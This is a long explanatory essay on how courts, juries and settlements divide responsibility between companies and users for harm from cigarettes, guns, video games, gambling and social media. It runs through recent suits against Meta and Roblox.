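Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, as a teenager, and died of lung cancer in 1984. The evidence about what she knew was mixed. Her husband showed her news reports linking smoking to cancer, and she prayed to a saint that she would not get it. But she had also seen many advertisements for Chesterfield, her first brand. One from 1952, headed "Play safe," described a medical specialist who had found no harm to smokers' noses and throats. She testified that she had believed tobacco companies "wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you."

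The 1988 verdict that put 80% of the responsibility on Rose Cipollone is a poor measure of how jurors divide responsibility when they can consider both sides' full conduct. Federal law, as the appeals court then read it, barred the jury from considering the companies' conduct after 1965, but the trial judge let the jury consider her smoking after that date. The jury could weigh about forty years of her behaviour but fewer than twenty-five of theirs. Judge Becker (1990), in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, called this "an unacceptable imbalance" and ordered a new trial on the failure-to-warn claim. The appeals court also set aside the $400,000 the jury had awarded her husband for Liggett's breach of a safety promise in its advertisements.

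In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the warning-label laws barred smokers from claiming that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but still let them sue the companies over broken promises, fraud and concealed research. The opinion explains why Congress might treat lawsuits as a form of regulation, quoting an earlier case that called the duty to pay damages "a potent method of governing conduct". The Cipollone family dropped the case later that year, after nine years of litigation, and collected nothing.

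### Why juries changed their minds

Until the mid-1990s, cigarette companies won almost every case that an individual smoker brought. Blaming the smoker helped them win, but so did the cost of suing them, which Daynard and Gottlieb call tremendous. Some state laws also protected the companies. California barred most smokers' suits from 1987 until 1998, and Texas passed a similar law in 1993.

From 1994 onwards, plaintiffs' lawyers obtained internal documents showing that tobacco companies had known for decades that nicotine was addictive while publicly denying it. This weakened the assumption-of-risk defence, because smokers cannot knowingly accept a danger that the maker has hidden, and addiction makes the choice less voluntary.

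Two trials from 1996 suggest how much the documents mattered. In a Florida case, Grady Carter's lawyers showed jurors evidence of fraud. Carter admitted on the stand, "I am responsible. I bought Lucky Strikes", but the jury awarded him and his wife $750,000. In the other case, *Rogers*, jurors did not see that evidence and decided that the smoker had accepted the risk. The smokers and juries were different, so the comparison is not proof, but smokers went on to win nearly half of the trials over about three years, after decades of losing. An appeals court threw out Carter's award because he had sued too late, but Florida's highest court restored it. In 2001 he became the first individual smoker to collect damages from an American cigarette company.

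The defence that everyone knew the risks also had a factual weakness, because people can know that smoking kills and still underestimate their own risk. Daynard and Gottlieb cite a 1999 survey of more than 3,000 adults in which only 40% of smokers thought they had an above-average risk of cancer, and only 29% thought they had an above-average risk of a heart attack. Among heavy smokers, the figures were 49% and 39%.

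### The 1998 settlement

In 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies for what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The taxpayers who had paid these bills had not chosen to smoke, so the companies could not easily ask a jury to assign the taxpayers a percentage of the fault. Florida went further with a 1994 law that barred the companies from using assumption of risk and similar defences when the state sued to recover its Medicaid costs. The companies replied that a state should have no better claim than the smokers it had treated, and that states had also collected cigarette taxes for decades.

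In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which required the tobacco companies to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying after that. The other four states had settled separately. Because the companies settled, no court issued a final ruling on whether smokers' choices should have reduced the states' claims. The states had the advantage that there was no individual smoker to blame, but they also had the companies' internal documents and more money than any smoker.

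The industry has survived the payments. Altria, which owns the maker of Marlboro in the United States, owed $2.8 billion in settlement charges at the end of March 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). About $660 million of that was added in the previous three months, when Altria earned an operating profit of almost $3 billion.

### Florida's verdicts by percentage

Florida juries have returned the longest series of verdicts dividing fault between smokers and cigarette companies. The series began with *Engle*, a class action filed in 1994 for all Florida smokers with smoking-related diseases. A jury awarded the class $145 billion in punitive damages in 2000, but the Florida Supreme Court ended the class action in 2006. Smokers then had to sue individually, but could rely on the first jury's findings that the companies had been negligent and had concealed the risks.

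Cigarette makers lost seven of the first nine trials, Insurance Journal (2009) reported. Two of those juries put 50% of the fault on the smoker and another put 57%. *Where Liability Found, Punitive Damages Not A Foregone Conclusion* (2017), an article by the law firm McGuireWoods, counts 40 trials against R.J. Reynolds between the start of 2016 and August 2017. Juries put some of the fault on the company in 29 of them and allowed punitive damages in 20.

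The percentages varied widely. In October 2015 a jury found a smoker named Gordon 98% responsible for her injuries. Her husband's lawyer had asked for $5 million, but the jury awarded $5,000, which came to $100 after subtracting her share of the blame, according to *R.J. Reynolds wins jury verdict in Gordon "Engle progeny" trial* (2015) by Jones Day, which defended R.J. Reynolds. In one of the last of these trials, the jury awarded $220,000 but put only 15% of the blame on R.J. Reynolds, according to CVN's *Jury hands down $220K verdict in tobacco trial over smoker's death*. The company would pay $33,000 if the court reduced the award to match.

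In Joan Schoeff's case, by contrast, her lawyers told the court that her late husband, James, shared the fault for smoking. *Plaintiffs Should Try Sharing in the Blame*, a 1999 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, had recommended this approach on the theory that jurors would dislike smokers less if the smokers admitted some fault. The jury found James Schoeff 25% at fault and awarded $10.5 million in compensatory damages and $30 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the compensatory damages to $7,875,000.

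In *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (Quince, 2017), the Florida Supreme Court reversed the cut in compensation. The state's comparative-negligence law does not apply to intentional wrongs, and the jury had found that R.J. Reynolds deliberately concealed information that Schoeff relied on. When a jury makes that finding, the smoker's share of the fault no longer reduces the compensation. The ruling resembles a common moral intuition that a person who deceives someone should not owe less because the victim believed the lie.

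The blame argument probably saved the companies more money before these trials than during them. When the Florida Supreme Court ended the class action, it named comparative fault as one of the individual questions that made a single case unworkable. Risi and Proctor put the number of potential claims at 800,000. By 2019, about 250 had reached trial, and the companies had settled others. Because so few claims reached trial, the companies paid for only a small share of the harm, whatever percentages the juries assigned. As of 27 April 2026, no *Engle* case was in trial against Philip Morris USA, and Altria's *Trial Schedule for Certain Cases* (2026) listed only one for the next two months.

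### What changed in the cigarette

The 1998 settlement changed marketing and price much more than the cigarette itself. It banned billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and it closed the industry's main lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute. The largest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack that month. Higher prices reduce smoking, especially among teenagers, so the agreement probably saved lives. But each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells, so, like any flat tax on sales, they do not reward a safer design.

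Earlier design changes had mostly reassured smokers without protecting them. Filters and "light" brands produced less tar in laboratory machines, but people who switched tended to inhale more deeply or smoke more. In 2014 the U.S. Surgeon General concluded that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer than smokers in 1964, despite smoking fewer cigarettes, and that changes in cigarette design had probably contributed. The share of American adults who smoke still fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12% by 2022, because of taxes, smoking bans and public information as well as lawsuits.

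Liability may even have discouraged a safer design. At the Cipollone trial, James Mold, a former research official at Liggett, testified that the company had developed a less carcinogenic cigarette but that its lawyers had blocked its sale. He said that selling it would have suggested that Liggett's other cigarettes were dangerous. Liggett disputed this account. If Mold was right, the company's denial that smoking was harmful gave it a reason not to improve its product, an effect that the standard economic models leave out. Regulation has since influenced design more directly. State laws required cigarettes less likely to start fires, and Congress banned most flavoured cigarettes in 2009.

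### The gun makers' case

Gun makers have a better shared-responsibility argument than cigarette makers had, because cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, whereas a murder requires someone else to decide to kill. Usually, the manufacturer broke no law. It sold a working gun to a licensed distributor, a licensed shop sold it to a buyer who passed a background check, and the gun later reached a criminal through theft or an illegal resale. Safety features could prevent some accidents and thefts, but any gun that works for self-defence can also be used for murder.

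The industry also objects to the cost of lawsuits that it expects to win. If thirty cities sue a small manufacturer and each case costs $500,000 to defend, the manufacturer spends $15 million even if no court finds it at fault. It may accept restrictions that no legislature has passed, just to end the cases. That would be a safety incentive, but it would depend little on whether the manufacturer did anything wrong.

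The best reply to manufacturers is that if a few dealers supply so many crime guns, manufacturers could refuse to supply the worst of them with little inconvenience to honest buyers. In 2000 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms reported that 1.2% of dealers accounted for 57% of the guns that police traced to a retail dealer still in business. But a trace does not prove that a dealer did anything wrong, and a large shop will have more of its guns traced simply because it sells more. The dispute therefore depends on what manufacturers knew about particular dealers and how many of the guns would have reached criminals by another route.

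### The city lawsuits

New Orleans sued gun makers in October 1998, mainly over missing safety features. Chicago, which banned handguns at the time, sued the following month and accused the industry of flooding suburban shops with guns that would end up in the city. More than thirty cities and counties eventually brought similar cases. Like the states that sued cigarette companies, they sought to recover their own costs, such as policing and hospital care. This approach helped them less than it had helped the states, because a gun maker could still blame the person who had fired the gun.

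Courts disagreed about whether that was enough to end a case. Ohio's highest court allowed Cincinnati's suit to proceed in 2002, but Illinois's highest court rejected Chicago's in 2004. None of the cities had won damages at trial when Congress intervened.

One private lawsuit shows how little a maker might pay even after losing. In 1999 a federal jury in Brooklyn found that fifteen gun makers had distributed their products carelessly. It valued the injuries of one surviving victim and his mother at $4 million, but held only three of the makers responsible for them, each in proportion to its share of the national handgun market. Together the three owed about $522,000, or 13%. They ended up owing nothing because New York's highest court ruled in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that the makers had no duty to the victims. The court found the link between the makers and the shootings too remote,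 but suggested that better evidence about particular groups of dealers might justify a narrower duty.

### Smith & Wesson's agreement

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, agreed to change its products and distribution if federal officials and several cities dropped or forwent lawsuits. It promised to supply external locks within 60 days and to build locks into its handguns within two years. It also agreed to make handguns that a child under six could not readily fire, and to spend 2% of its revenue on developing guns that only an authorised user could fire. Its dealers would have to follow a code of conduct, under which they could sell at gun shows only if every seller there ran background checks.

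Gun owners responded to the agreement by boycotting Smith & Wesson, and the National Rifle Association accused the company of surrendering. Sales fell and the company laid off workers. Tomkins, the British group that had bought Smith & Wesson for about $112 million in 1987, sold it in 2001 for $15 million to a buyer that also took on its debts. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement, and no other large manufacturer signed it.

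According to Daynard and Gottlieb, lawsuits were the biggest threat to cigarette companies by the end of the 1990s. Smith & Wesson settled to escape its lawsuits, then lost business because its customers objected to the settlement. The risk of losing customers is part of a firm's safety incentive, but in this case it worked against safety.

 

Many boycotters objected to the rules for dealers, or to the company's making any deal with the Clinton administration, so the boycott does not prove that gun owners dislike safer guns. Buyers could also punish Smith & Wesson easily by switching to rivals that had not signed. A rule that bound every manufacturer would have left them no such alternative, which is one reason to set safety standards by law instead of through individual settlements. The company did build locks into many of its revolvers. Other manufacturers preferred to give away separate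 locks, which protect a child only if the owner uses them.

### The 2005 immunity law

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in October 2005. It bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm caused by someone's unlawful misuse of the product, and it ended cases already in court. Its findings repeat the industry's argument that lawful businesses should not be liable for what criminals do.

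The law has six exceptions. Victims can sue a seller who knowingly transferred a gun for use in a crime and was convicted of it, or one who supplied a gun to an obviously dangerous buyer. They can also sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation led to the harm. The other exceptions cover broken contracts and warranties, certain enforcement actions by the U.S. Attorney General, and defects in design or manufacture.

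The exception for defects has a limit. If someone fired the gun through a deliberate act that was also a crime, the law treats that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. Juries normally divide responsibility among everyone who contributed, but here Congress assigned all of it to the shooter in advance. The maker bears none, even if the missing safety feature would have been cheap.

The Illinois Supreme Court applied this limit to a child in *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009). A thirteen-year-old boy found his father's Beretta pistol, removed the magazine and assumed the gun was empty. He pulled the trigger, and the round still in the chamber killed his friend. The friend's parents argued that the pistol should have had a device that guards against this mistake by stopping the gun from firing without a magazine. The court held that the law barred their claim even though the boy had not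 meant to fire a bullet, because he had chosen to pull the trigger and his recklessness was an offence.

Gun makers still face claims over accidents that involve no crime, but they face less regulation than most manufacturers because Congress has kept the Consumer Product Safety Commission from setting standards for guns. Some makers improve their designs anyway. In 2017 SIG Sauer offered to modify its P320 pistols for free after tests showed that they could fire when dropped. In 2025 New Hampshire, where the company is based, barred suits that call a gun defective merely because it lacks certain optional safety features.

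### The suits that remain

The largest payment came under the exception for violations of marketing laws. In 2012, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. Nine victims' families sued Remington, which owned the brand, arguing that its militaristic advertising violated the state's unfair trade practices law. Connecticut's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022.

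Remington's insurers paid the settlement. The company had gone bankrupt and sold its brands by then, so the settlement gave it no reason to change a product or an advertisement. Other gun makers may have become more careful about marketing, especially if their insurers raised premiums. No jury ever decided whether the advertisements had influenced the gunman, a point the industry's trade association quickly stressed.

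Mexico tried to use the same exception on a larger scale. In 2021 it sued several American gun makers, accusing them of knowingly helping corrupt dealers supply drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales, since they sold to distributors and Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales they had assisted. In her view, failing to police dealers more strictly did not amount to taking part in their crimes.

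The ruling did not decide whether the makers could have cut the flow of guns cheaply. An economist would ask that first, but under the immunity law it is irrelevant unless a maker has broken some other law. States have responded to the immunity law by passing laws whose violation can expose makers to suit. New York's, enacted in 2021, requires gun companies to take reasonable steps to keep their products from reaching criminals, and a federal appeals court rejected a general challenge to it in July 2025.

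A small illegal device called a switch turns many Glock pistols into machine guns. Chicago sued Glock in 2024 for refusing to change the design that makes this so easy. New Jersey and Minnesota sued later that year, and Glock has since changed its pistols. Glock could fairly reply that it does not make switches and that fitting one is a serious crime. But criminals had been fitting them for years, so the misuse was foreseeable, and only Glock could change the design of every new pistol.

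In October 2025 California passed a law that, from July 2026, stops dealers from selling pistols that are easy to convert in this way. Within weeks Glock announced it would discontinue many of its models and replace them with a new "V" series, whose altered internal parts make the usual switches harder to fit. The company described this as a business decision to simplify its range. The timing suggests that the law and the lawsuits contributed, although nobody outside Glock can say how much. The redesign also leaves millions of older pistols unchanged, and its value depends on how quickly people who make switches adapt them to the new parts.

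## The record of gaming and social media firms

Video-game publishers got much of their legal protection from the Supreme Court, which treats games as speech, whereas gun makers got theirs from Congress. Social media firms relied for years on Section 230 but have recently started to lose in court. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young users. In August, Meta agreed to pay American states and territories about $12 billion, and more if its rivals accept similar terms.

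Casinos and bookmakers use "gaming" to mean gambling, while most other people use it to mean video games. Both industries make shared-responsibility arguments. Video-game firms usually assign part of the responsibility to parents, while gambling firms assign it to the adult who places the bet.

### Age ratings and the Brown ruling

In 1993 US senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to regulate them unless publishers rated their own products. The publishers responded by founding the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which still assigns age ratings to American games. Since then the industry has answered most calls for new laws by saying that parents can learn what a game contains from its label and decide whether to allow it.

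Shops at first largely ignored the ratings. The Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over. About 85% succeeded in 2000, but only 13% did a decade later. The threat of legislation probably contributed to the drop, since several states passed laws against such sales in those years.

A 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. Parents could still buy the games for their children. The Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* in 2011. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state needs a compelling reason to restrict speech, and that California did not have one. The studies California cited found correlations with small effects, such as children making louder noises in the minutes after playing a violent game, and cartoons had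 similar effects.

California also argued that it was helping parents. Scalia answered that the rating system already gave parents most of this help, and that the remaining gap was too modest to justify a law. He added that some of the parents the law claimed to help might not mind their children buying the games. The industry's division of duties between publishers and parents thus became a legal reason to forbid regulation. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer cited a 2009 report in which a fifth of under-17s could still buy the games, and noted that millions of children were regularly home alone while their parents worked.

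The industry's argument about the causes of harm was fairly accurate for violence, because the evidence that games made children violent was weak. It is less persuasive for features that can harm a child directly, such as spending systems and chat with strangers. *Brown* also gives these features less protection, since a state can often regulate how a game takes money without restricting what it depicts.

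### Random rewards and open chat

Many games sell random rewards, often called loot boxes. Players pay before learning which item they will get, so the purchase resembles a bet, although the prize is usually something like a virtual footballer or a costume. The rating board responded in 2020 with a label for games whose purchases include random items.

Governments disagree about whether labels and parental supervision are enough protection against loot boxes. Belgium's gambling regulator declared in 2018 that paid loot boxes broke the law, and several large publishers withdrew them there. Leon Xiao, a legal researcher, later checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium and found random rewards in 82 of them, so the ban had changed a few prominent games more than the market as a whole. Britain decided in 2022 not to extend its gambling law to loot boxes, and asked the industry to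 stop children from buying them without a parent's approval. In January 2025 the publisher of the game *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. That rule still leaves the decision to parents, but it blocks the purchase unless they approve it.

Epic Games, the publisher of *Fortnite*, connected children to strangers by voice and text by default and left families to turn chat off. According to the Federal Trade Commission, employees had urged Epic to change the default, but the company instead added an off switch that was hard to find. In 2022 Epic agreed to pay $275 million for breaking children's privacy law and to turn chat off by default for children and teenagers, a setting that cost little to build.

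### Roblox and its advice to parents

Roblox is a platform where more than 100 million people play games that other users have made. Adults have posed as children there to befriend and sexually exploit young players. BBC News' *Keep kids off Roblox if you're worried, its CEO tells parents* quotes the chief executive, Dave Baszucki, advising worried parents, "don't let your kids be on Roblox." Outlook Respawn's *roblox ceo interview sparks child safety concerns yet again* reports that he called a parent "the ultimate arbiter of responsibility" in a podcast interview.

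This is sensible advice about whether a child should use Roblox at all. A parent who follows it also takes a customer away, which gives the company a reason to make the platform safer. But this works only if parents know how dangerous the platform is, and they depend heavily on what the company tells them.

Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a mother, identified only as Myra, says she reviewed Roblox's website and set several parental controls for her eight-year-old daughter. A man in Australia then posed as a child, sent the girl sexual messages and arranged to meet her, but the FBI intercepted him. If Myra's account is right, she had done what Roblox asks of parents. The missing safeguard was a check on the man's age, which Roblox was far better placed to make than she was.

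Roblox can fairly reply that the man committed the crime. It can also point to Discord, a messaging app that many of the lawsuits also name, because adults who meet children on Roblox often move the conversation there. This resembles the gun makers' defence, but Roblox runs its own servers and can see who is talking to whom, whereas a gun maker can't see what happens to a pistol after selling it.

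Roblox also wants to keep these disputes away from juries. Its terms of use require customers to take claims to arbitration, where a hired arbitrator decides the case in private. Tobacco companies began to lose when juries saw their internal documents, so private hearings could protect Roblox even if arbitrators treat each family fairly. By June 2026 it faced more than 150 child-safety suits in federal court and scores more in state courts. Several judges had refused to send sexual-abuse claims to arbitration, and Claims Journal expected the company's appeals to last at least until the end of the year. Meta and Snap, which face similar claims, have chosen not to enforce their own arbitration clauses.

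Judges have been skeptical of the argument that children signed away their right to a trial. At an October hearing over claims that Roblox and others ran an illegal gambling business, a federal appeals judge asked whether nine-year-olds should have to testify about entering a contract, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*. Los Angeles County is also suing Roblox over child safety, and Law360's *Roblox Struggles To Shake LA County Public Nuisance Suit* reported in September that the judge seemed ready to let the case continue.

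Roblox has settled with several states for a total of about $60 million, a modest sum for a company worth about $40 billion. Twin Cities News Talk's *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million* (2026) reports that $9 million of Mississippi's $14 million will pay for digital literacy education, so most of the payment goes towards teaching users to protect themselves. Kansas obtained about $10 million over three years, and KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M* describes Roblox's promise of safeguards that include grouping chat by age by default. The rest of the total comes from an earlier $35.8 million settlement with other states.

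Since 2024, Roblox has nonetheless limited whom young children can talk to, and in January 2026 it began requiring users worldwide to pass an age check before they could chat. It made these changes as lawsuits multiplied and as Australia and other countries tightened their rules, so the changes cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

### The Reno model of responsible gambling

In 2004 the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer proposed a framework for responsible gambling that became known as the Reno model. It divides the work of preventing harm among players, gambling operators, governments, health services and the wider community. Under the model, operators should inform players honestly and avoid exploiting them, and governments should set the rules. It leaves the final decision to gamble to the player, who needs good information to make it.

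Most people who gamble come to no serious harm, and the model suits them well. Linda Hancock and Garry Smith argued in 2017 that the model had led regulators in several countries to focus on players' behaviour and neglect the design of gambling products and the operators' duty of care. The three psychologists who developed the model replied that it was compatible with a public-health approach. All three disclosed that they had received funding from the gambling industry.

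One weakness of the shared-responsibility model is that even well-meaning operators have a strong financial reason not to act when a customer is in trouble, though they can often see the trouble from the customer's account. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government research body, estimated that problem gamblers account for about 40% of spending on gaming machines. If an operator persuaded them to halve their spending, it would lose about 20% of its machine income.

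A British case shows how courts can add to this problem. Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to close his telephone account and stop taking his bets. The company failed to, and he lost about £2 million in six months. The courts agreed in 2008 that William Hill had broken its duty to him, but awarded him nothing because they concluded that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway.

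That may well have been true, but if every bookmaker can use the same defence, none has to pay for ignoring such a request, even when honouring it would have cost little. A market-wide scheme was the better solution, and Britain later built one that lets people block themselves from all licensed online operators at once.

Britain also changed the product itself. Until 2019, customers in betting shops could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds on electronic roulette machines. The government cut the maximum to £2, which limited losses whether or not a player was behaving responsibly. William Hill then announced that it would close about 700 shops. The closures eliminated jobs, but they also suggest that those shops had depended heavily on large stakes.

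### The Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube

The first jury verdict on whether social media companies had designed addictive products came on 25 March 2026. It followed a bellwether trial in Los Angeles, a test case used to gauge how similar lawsuits are likely to fare. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., testified that she had started using social media as young as six, and that she had become addicted and her mental health had worsened as a result. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

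Because of Section 230, the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll instead of on what other users had posted. Meta's lawyers focused on her life, taking the jury through health records that described emotional abuse and bullying and using her messages to show a troubled relationship with her mother. They also played testimony from a former therapist who did not recall social media as her main problem.

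Some of this was relevant, since abuse and bullying can cause depression on their own. But California law requires only that a product be a "substantial factor" in causing an injury, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. After the verdict, a Meta spokesperson called teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and denied that anyone could link it to one app, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The first part of that statement is true, but the jury did not have to find that a single app was the only cause.

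The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that this was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It also found that both companies had acted with malice and awarded another $3 million in punitive damages, split in about the same way (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026).

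California lets a defendant reduce what it owes for pain and suffering by proving that someone else was partly at fault, even someone who was not sued. In this case the jury assigned all of the fault to the two companies and none to the plaintiff, her parents, TikTok or Snap. The defence had argued that several others were to blame, but this had no visible effect on how the award was divided.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would too. YouTube's lawyers had argued that likes, notifications and curated feeds are forms of expression, so a jury cannot punish a company for them. If an appeals court agrees, it could give the design of feeds something like the protection that *Brown* gave the content of games.

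Meta's share of the $6 million is about $4.2 million. The company made about $60 billion in 2025, so it earns that much in less than an hour. One such verdict gives it almost no reason to change a product. But thousands of similar suits are pending, and losing 3,000 of them for the same amount each would cost it $12.6 billion.

### What later juries may hear about families

In September 2026 the two sides disputed whether jurors in later trials may hear about violence in plaintiffs' homes. The companies have a fair reason to want this evidence, because a jury that knows nothing about a violent father may blame an app for harm he caused. The evidence can also mislead, since jurors may conclude that a child from a violent home would have been unhappy anyway and not consider whether the app added to the harm.

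Trouble at home can also make a child more vulnerable to a product. Jurors in Los Angeles heard about an internal Meta survey of teenagers and parents, in which teenagers with more difficult lives reported less control over their social media use. If that is right, a hard childhood is partly a reason for Meta to take more care, because the company knows that many of its users have had one. American courts generally hold a careless defendant responsible for a victim's full injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile.

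No later jury in the Los Angeles cases has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with every company. A second trial began on 28 October with two more teenagers, who said they had used YouTube from as early as age three. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta had settled with both by 30 October. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

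These settlements suggest that the companies see a real risk of losing, but they could also have paid to avoid bad publicity and legal costs. Because of the settlements, the only example of how a jury divides the blame in these cases is one verdict, now under appeal.

### New Mexico's two-part case

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health, and that it had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on its apps. As in the states' tobacco lawsuits, the plaintiff was a government, so Meta had no individual child's family to blame.

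In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay an additional $567 million to fund state programmes, ruling that the company was a public nuisance, meaning that it was harming the community as a whole (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). He compared Meta's platforms to factories that pollute, with psychological harm to children as the pollution. The comparison helps show why a family's failings do not settle what the company should do. A factory that fills a town's air with soot should still fit a filter if the filter is cheap, even if many of the residents smoke.

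The judge also ordered changes to the product, including warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, but he did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he reasoned that rivals use the same features, so restricting only Meta would harm the company. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), a local site's summary of other reporting, adds that he had concerns about free speech and Section 230. Meta said it would appeal, and it has no deadline for making the changes.

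The combined $942 million did not alarm investors, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). That sum is about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. In October, another New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion in a separate privacy case. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that Facebook's promise to users that they controlled their own data "was false."

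That case exposes a weakness in many shared-responsibility arguments, although it was not about children's mental health. A company can reasonably ask users to protect their own privacy only if its controls work as it says they do. Meta's share price rose 2% after the ruling, perhaps because investors expected the company to win its appeal.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. A federal appeals court had declined Meta's request to stop the case, explaining that Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. On 26 August, less than ten days after the trial began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. Meta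 denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. The other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar duties and payments. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives slightly higher figures, about $12.7 billion and $5.3 billion, and makes the second amount depend only on YouTube and TikTok. Meta will pay in instalments over ten years. The larger guaranteed figure is about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly 2% of Meta's 2025 profit.

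The money will not by itself make a safer product more profitable, because Meta owes most of it regardless of what it does next. The changes to the product matter more. Meta must include most of them in teenagers' accounts for ten years, and their value depends on the default settings.

| Feature | What happens if the teenager and parents do nothing |
|---|---|
| Daily use | The apps stop after two hours in total |
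| Night | The apps block feeds and posting from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| School hours | Most notifications stay silent from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. |
| Like counts | The apps hide them |
| Personalised feed | It continues |
| Autoplay | It continues |
| Infinite scroll | It continues |

Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said that the settlement "puts too much emphasis on parental controls" and too little on the design of the apps. That criticism does not fit the time limit and the night block, which protect teenagers even if their parents have never heard of them. The two-hour limit stays on unless a parent removes it. Her objection is much stronger for personalised feeds and autoplay, which stay on unless a teenager or parent turns them off. The lawsuits blamed these, among other features, for compulsive use. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that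 the settlement does not address infinite scroll at all.

All the defaults also depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. The settlement gives it a year to sort users into children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. Meta accepts that duty, but argues that app stores should verify ages and pass the information on. A single check by Apple or Google could cover every app on a phone, which might be cheaper and more private than dozens of separate checks. But Meta can already see how its users behave, so it can catch many false birthdays without waiting for the app stores.

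An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, which limits what parents and researchers can learn and makes it harder for customers to reward a safer product.

### Can one company act alone?

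Meta used the settlement to call on its competitors to act too. "We cannot do it alone," it wrote, because teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". This is a real problem. Smith & Wesson lost customers to rivals when it accepted rules that those rivals had not, and Calvert's bookmaker escaped liability because Calvert could have lost his money elsewhere.

A restriction can still do good when some use moves to other apps. Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and a limit cuts this to two. If 40 minutes of the lost hour go to TikTok, the teenager still spends 20 minutes less on social media. The limit does good overall unless a minute on TikTok is at least one and a half times as harmful as a minute on Instagram. But Instagram loses a full hour of advertising, and TikTok gains 40 minutes. A company that acts alone can therefore help the public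 while hurting itself, but Meta argues as if the effects on the public and the company were the same.

In 2024 Meta introduced accounts for teenagers with automatic protections, which showed that it can also act without waiting for TikTok to agree. Many teenagers use Instagram because their friends do, so a moderate restriction may drive away fewer of them than Meta fears.

The settlement requires Meta to lengthen the night block and tighten the daily limit only if its competitors accept similar duties. For that to happen, YouTube and TikTok would have to adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks. If one hour is better for teenagers than two, Meta could set that limit now, although it would lose more business by doing so before its rivals.

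The payments make agreement less likely. According to Meta, YouTube and TikTok would each have to match the $5.3 billion that Meta would owe if they joined. That gives them a strong reason to refuse, and Meta doesn't have to pay the money if they do. Meta still has some reason to want them to join, because otherwise its competitors would be less restricted than it is. But a law that bound every platform would solve the problem more reliably.

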